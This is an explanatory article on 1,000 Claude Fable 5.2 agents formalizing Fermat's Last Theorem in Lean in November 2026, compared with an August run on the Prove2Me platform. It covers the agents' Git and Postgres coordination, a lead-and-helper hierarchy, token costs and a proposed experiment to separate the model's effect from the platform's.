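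People have also started using the Fermat code to explain the proof. A reader in the Hacker News thread linked to tutorials called `flt_for_human`, which explain steps of the proof in ordinary mathematical language. The reader thought that AI agents would have struggled to write them without the formal proof as an outline. The reader also advised people to download the whole project before reading it, because one folder held so many theorem files that GitHub would not display most of them.

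## The November 2026 repeat with 1,000 agents

On 9 November 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Martin and colleagues reported that 1,000 agents running an early version of the model had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem again. They worked without Prove2Me or a researcher's steering and finished in 28.7 hours, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) rounds to 30. The agents used a third as many output tokens as the August team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

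Martin and colleagues call this a toy experiment. They wanted to know whether a newer model could organize such a large project with general-purpose software. *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) describes it as a show of strength rather than a new proof.

### What the team started with

In August, people wrote only the final theorem in Lean. In November, they gave the agents 60 statements to prove, consisting of the final theorem and 59 milestones, each with a one-line informal description. The agents also received:

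- the definitions that the 60 statements use
- 47 lemmas that agents had proved in the August run
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route to the theorem.

The 60 statements and their definitions were a lot of help. 凤凰网's *最强Fable 5.2震撼发布！费马大定理30小时形式化，全面碾压Opus 5.5* (2026), a Chinese article on the launch, says the researchers supplied no mathematical reference material, which may be true if that means papers and textbooks.

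The definitions may have saved the most work. The August agents had to define objects such as Jacobians of modular curves before they could state theorems about them, and a bad definition could have spoiled everything built on it. Since the 47 lemmas came from the August code, the definitions presumably did too, and so would already have supported one complete proof. If the milestones also came from that code, the November agents did not have to worry that one was false, as card K1 had been.

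The supplied statements and definitions also settled some questions that Tianyi Peng had advised on during the August run, such as the "Jacobian as a scheme". Humans therefore gave some of their direction while preparing the run rather than during it.

The agents still had to plan most of the proof. It was about 1.9 million lines long, or 31,000 lines for each of the 60 statements. The August team had divided its proof into 29,511 cards, nearly 500 times as many pieces.

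The benefit of the 47 lemmas is harder to judge because a lemma's value depends on its place in the proof. A lemma might save a few hundred lines near the bottom of the dependency graph but could replace thousands of cards near the top.

### How a proof reached the main branch

Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its own lightweight virtual machine (a simulated computer). The sandbox contained Lean, Mathlib and a copy of the project. The agent had a file editor and a shell, which is a program for typing commands. A typical piece of work went through these steps:

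1. The agent claimed a task in a shared database and could read other agents' notes there.
2. It wrote the proof on its own Git branch, a separate line of changes that other agents' edits do not affect.
3. It compiled the proof in its sandbox and checked it with Lean's tools.
4. It opened a merge request, which asks to add the changes to the main branch.
5. An automatic grader checked the proofs of the 60 statements on the main branch.
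6. The agent logged the finished work in the database.

The sandboxes had no internet access, and a gateway carried all their requests to the model, the Git repository and the database. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

A common main branch had led to long merge queues in the textbook project by Gloeckle and colleagues. The November team had only 60 statements to submit for grading, an average of one every 29 minutes. A queue with half-hour builds could almost keep up with that pace, although the agents must also have merged many supporting lemmas. One advantage of a common branch is that Lean can compile the whole project from the start, whereas the August team had to join its separate files at the end.

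### Why one machine was not enough

Martin and colleagues tried running a whole team on one shared machine before they gave every agent its own virtual machine. The shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, when more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

Lean makes this problem likely because every agent keeps compiling files. Even the 96-core machine on which Anthropic built the August proof would give each of 100 agents less than one core. One agent's unusually heavy proof can also use up memory that others on a shared machine need, whereas on separate machines it would normally crash only that agent's sandbox.

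The researchers had tried this kind of setup before the 1,000-agent team. They improved the harness between runs, but nobody steered the agents during the successful run.

### Why the agents shared a database

Agents on separate machines cannot see each other's files, so they needed another way to share information. Martin and colleagues gave them Postgres, a widely used database, which the agents controlled with SQL, the standard language for reading and changing tables. An agent could claim a task with a command like this one, in which the names are made up:

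```sql
UPDATE tasks
SET owner = 'helper_417', status = 'claimed'
WHERE id = 23 AND status = 'open';
```

If two agents try to claim task 23 at the same moment, Postgres lets one command finish and makes the other wait. The second command then changes nothing because the task is no longer open, so the agent that sent it knows to pick another task. This kind of all-or-nothing change is called a transaction.

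Martin and colleagues give three reasons for choosing SQL. It has general tools for organizing information, its transactions can handle 1,000 agents writing at once, and Claude can already use the language.

The text files that Carlini's agents used also keep two agents from taking the same task, but a database can answer questions about the whole project too. Suppose that the agents also keep a table called `needs`, which records the other tasks that each task relies on. This query then finds the unproved results that hold up the most work:

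```sql
SELECT needs.prerequisite, COUNT(*) AS waiting
FROM needs
JOIN tasks ON tasks.id = needs.prerequisite
WHERE tasks.status <> 'proved'
GROUP BY needs.prerequisite
ORDER BY waiting DESC;
```

The result is a list of priorities, which is part of what Peng supplied in August. A team can therefore recreate some of Prove2Me's functions with two tables and a short query.

However, the result depends on the accuracy of the agents' entries. Prove2Me takes its dependency graph from the imports of proofs that Lean has accepted. In a general database, an agent might mark a task as proved too early or forget to record a dependency. Lean would still reject a bad proof, but other agents might waste time in the meantime.

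### One lead and 999 helpers

Martin and colleagues imposed only one structure, a hierarchy. They told one agent, the lead, to split the problem into parts and assign them. They told the other 999 to expect work from the lead and to ask it if a task was unclear. They gave no further advice on how to organize the team or prove the theorem.

If the lead had divided the 28.7 hours equally among the helpers, each would have received 103 seconds of its attention, so it could not have supervised them all closely. The agents claimed tasks through the database, so the helpers probably chose some of their own work. They also shared notes there and kept their plans in the Git repository. People had provided the hierarchy, the database and the first division of the proof, but the agents decided how to use the tools. 凤凰网's claim that the agents invented their own method of coordination is therefore only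 partly right.

The harness also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders, or one every hour and a half if they were evenly spaced. Each gave the time remaining and encouraged the lead to keep going. The reminders contained no mathematics and did not favour any branch, so they were much less specific than Peng's request to finish Mazur's theorem soon.

The reminders may still have mattered. AutoformBot's orchestrator sometimes stopped assigning work on difficult theorems, and a lead with 999 helpers could do even more damage by giving up early. Measuring the reminders' effect would require repeating the run without them.

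### The two runs compared

| | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 (one lead and 999 helpers) |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, with a harness based on Claude Code | Git, a Postgres database and a lead agent |
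| Starting material | The final statement, Mathlib, code from the failed attempts and from earlier human projects | 60 statements with their definitions, a one-sentence route, 47 proved lemmas and Mathlib |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional instructions from Peng | None, apart from 19 automatic reminders |

The August run lasted about 260 hours, so the November team was nine times as fast. It was faster because it needed about a third as many tokens and generated them about three times as quickly, at roughly 70 million an hour compared with 23 million.

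The second factor is surprisingly small for a team at least ten times as large. November agents averaged about 70,000 tokens an hour each. If there were between 24 and 96 agents in August, they averaged between 240,000 and 960,000 each. The November helpers may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean, for the model or for something useful to do. The August agents might also have used subagents that Anthropic did not count separately.

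The larger team finished in fewer days but probably did not use less agent time. The November agents had up to 28,700 agent-hours between them, while 96 agents working throughout the August run would have had about 25,000.

The agents used about 1,100 tokens per finished line, compared with 460 in August, because the proof shrank more than the token count. They may have spent more of their effort finding short arguments or coordinating. The token totals include reasoning and failed proofs, so the ratio is a poor measure of how efficiently an agent writes Lean.

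Less copying cannot fully explain why the November proof is shorter, because the August code would still be more than four times as long without its exact copies and generated boilerplate. The newer model may have found simpler arguments, and the supplied milestones would have kept it from some detours. The 47 lemmas also replaced some code, though their effect on the line count depends on whether the total includes their proofs.

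The November output would have cost about $80,000 at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, compared with $300,000 in the same kind of estimate for August. Most of the difference comes from using fewer tokens, and the rest from the lower price. Neither estimate includes input tokens or machines, and the November run needed 1,000 virtual machines.

### Was Prove2Me necessary?

The agents in the November run formalized the theorem using Git and Postgres instead of Prove2Me, the platform that Columbia DAPLab says "made it possible" for Claude to produce the first computer-checked proof. The run is a counterexample to DAPLab's claim if the claim means that no team of agents could formalize the theorem without Prove2Me.

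But the November team started with 47 lemmas that the August agents had proved through Prove2Me, and probably with their definitions as well, so the platform contributed indirectly to the second proof. A team that had to write its own milestones and definitions would better test whether Prove2Me is necessary.

The claim could also mean that the August model needed Prove2Me to succeed. The November run cannot test this because it used a different model. Chen and colleagues' explanation for the earlier failures is still plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic can rule out other causes, such as a weaker model or a smaller team.

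The best evidence that the model matters is a comparison reported by 凤凰网. Opus 5.5, a Claude model that Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, ran for 18 hours, reached 26% and then got completely stuck. If it had the same harness and starting material as Fable 5.2, the tools alone cannot explain the November success. The comparison is useful but falls short of a proper experiment, because the article does not give the size of the Opus team, the number of runs or what the percentage measures.

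Such a difference would fit other early impressions of the two models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks. Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem is all three, and a model that makes slightly fewer planning mistakes could do much better when one mistake affects hundreds of later steps.

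The larger team could also have helped by leaving each agent much less of its own work to remember. November agents generated about two million output tokens each on average, enough to fill a one-million-token context window twice, while August agents averaged between 62 and 250 million. Tool results and other agents' notes also take up space, but losing track of the project may still have been a smaller problem, even without a better model or platform.

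The November agents worked without a specialized mathematics platform, but they could still look in a shared database to see who was doing what. The run therefore does not show that a strong model can do without an organized record.

Martin and colleagues think the experiment suggests that a team of such models can finish a long and ambitious project while staying within the safety limits that people set for it. This conclusion is narrower than a verdict on Prove2Me, and it does not depend on knowing whether the model, the team size or the supplied statements helped most.

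### Separating the model from the platform

A fair test would change one thing at a time. The simplest version uses the August model and Fable 5.2, each with Prove2Me and with the general tools:

| | Prove2Me | Git and Postgres |
|---|---|---|
| August model | Run A | Run B |
| Fable 5.2 | Run C | Run D |

All four teams would need the same number of agents, starting material, token budget and time limit. No researcher should steer any of them, and all should receive the same reminders.

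If run A succeeded and run B failed, that would show that the August model needed the platform. If runs C and D then did equally well, the newer model would not need the platform. If A and B both succeeded, something other than the missing platform probably caused the earlier failures. The actual August and November runs resemble A and D, but they differ in too many other ways to substitute for them.

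Each combination would need several runs, because an early mistake or a machine failure could decide the result of a single run. If researchers ran each combination three times and each model used as many tokens as before, the output alone would cost about $2.3 million at the list prices for Fable 5.1 and 5.2. They could spend less by testing one branch, such as Mazur's theorem, and counting how many of its milestones each team proved. They could then repeat the test without the supplied milestones, or with 100 agents instead of 1,000.

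They would also have to consider whether the models had seen the August proof in training. Anthropic published it in September, so a later model might have learned parts of it. The November sandboxes kept agents from downloading the proof, but could not stop them from using anything they remembered from training. Using a large theorem that nobody has formalized would avoid this problem.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran a similar comparison on a software project. It had several swarms of agents each spend 12 hours building a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers varied the model generation, the number of agents and the prompt. The basic prompt told agents to form teams and work together, while another specified which types of teams to form. A Fermat experiment could test the lead-and-helper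 hierarchy the same way, since it also differed from the August setup.
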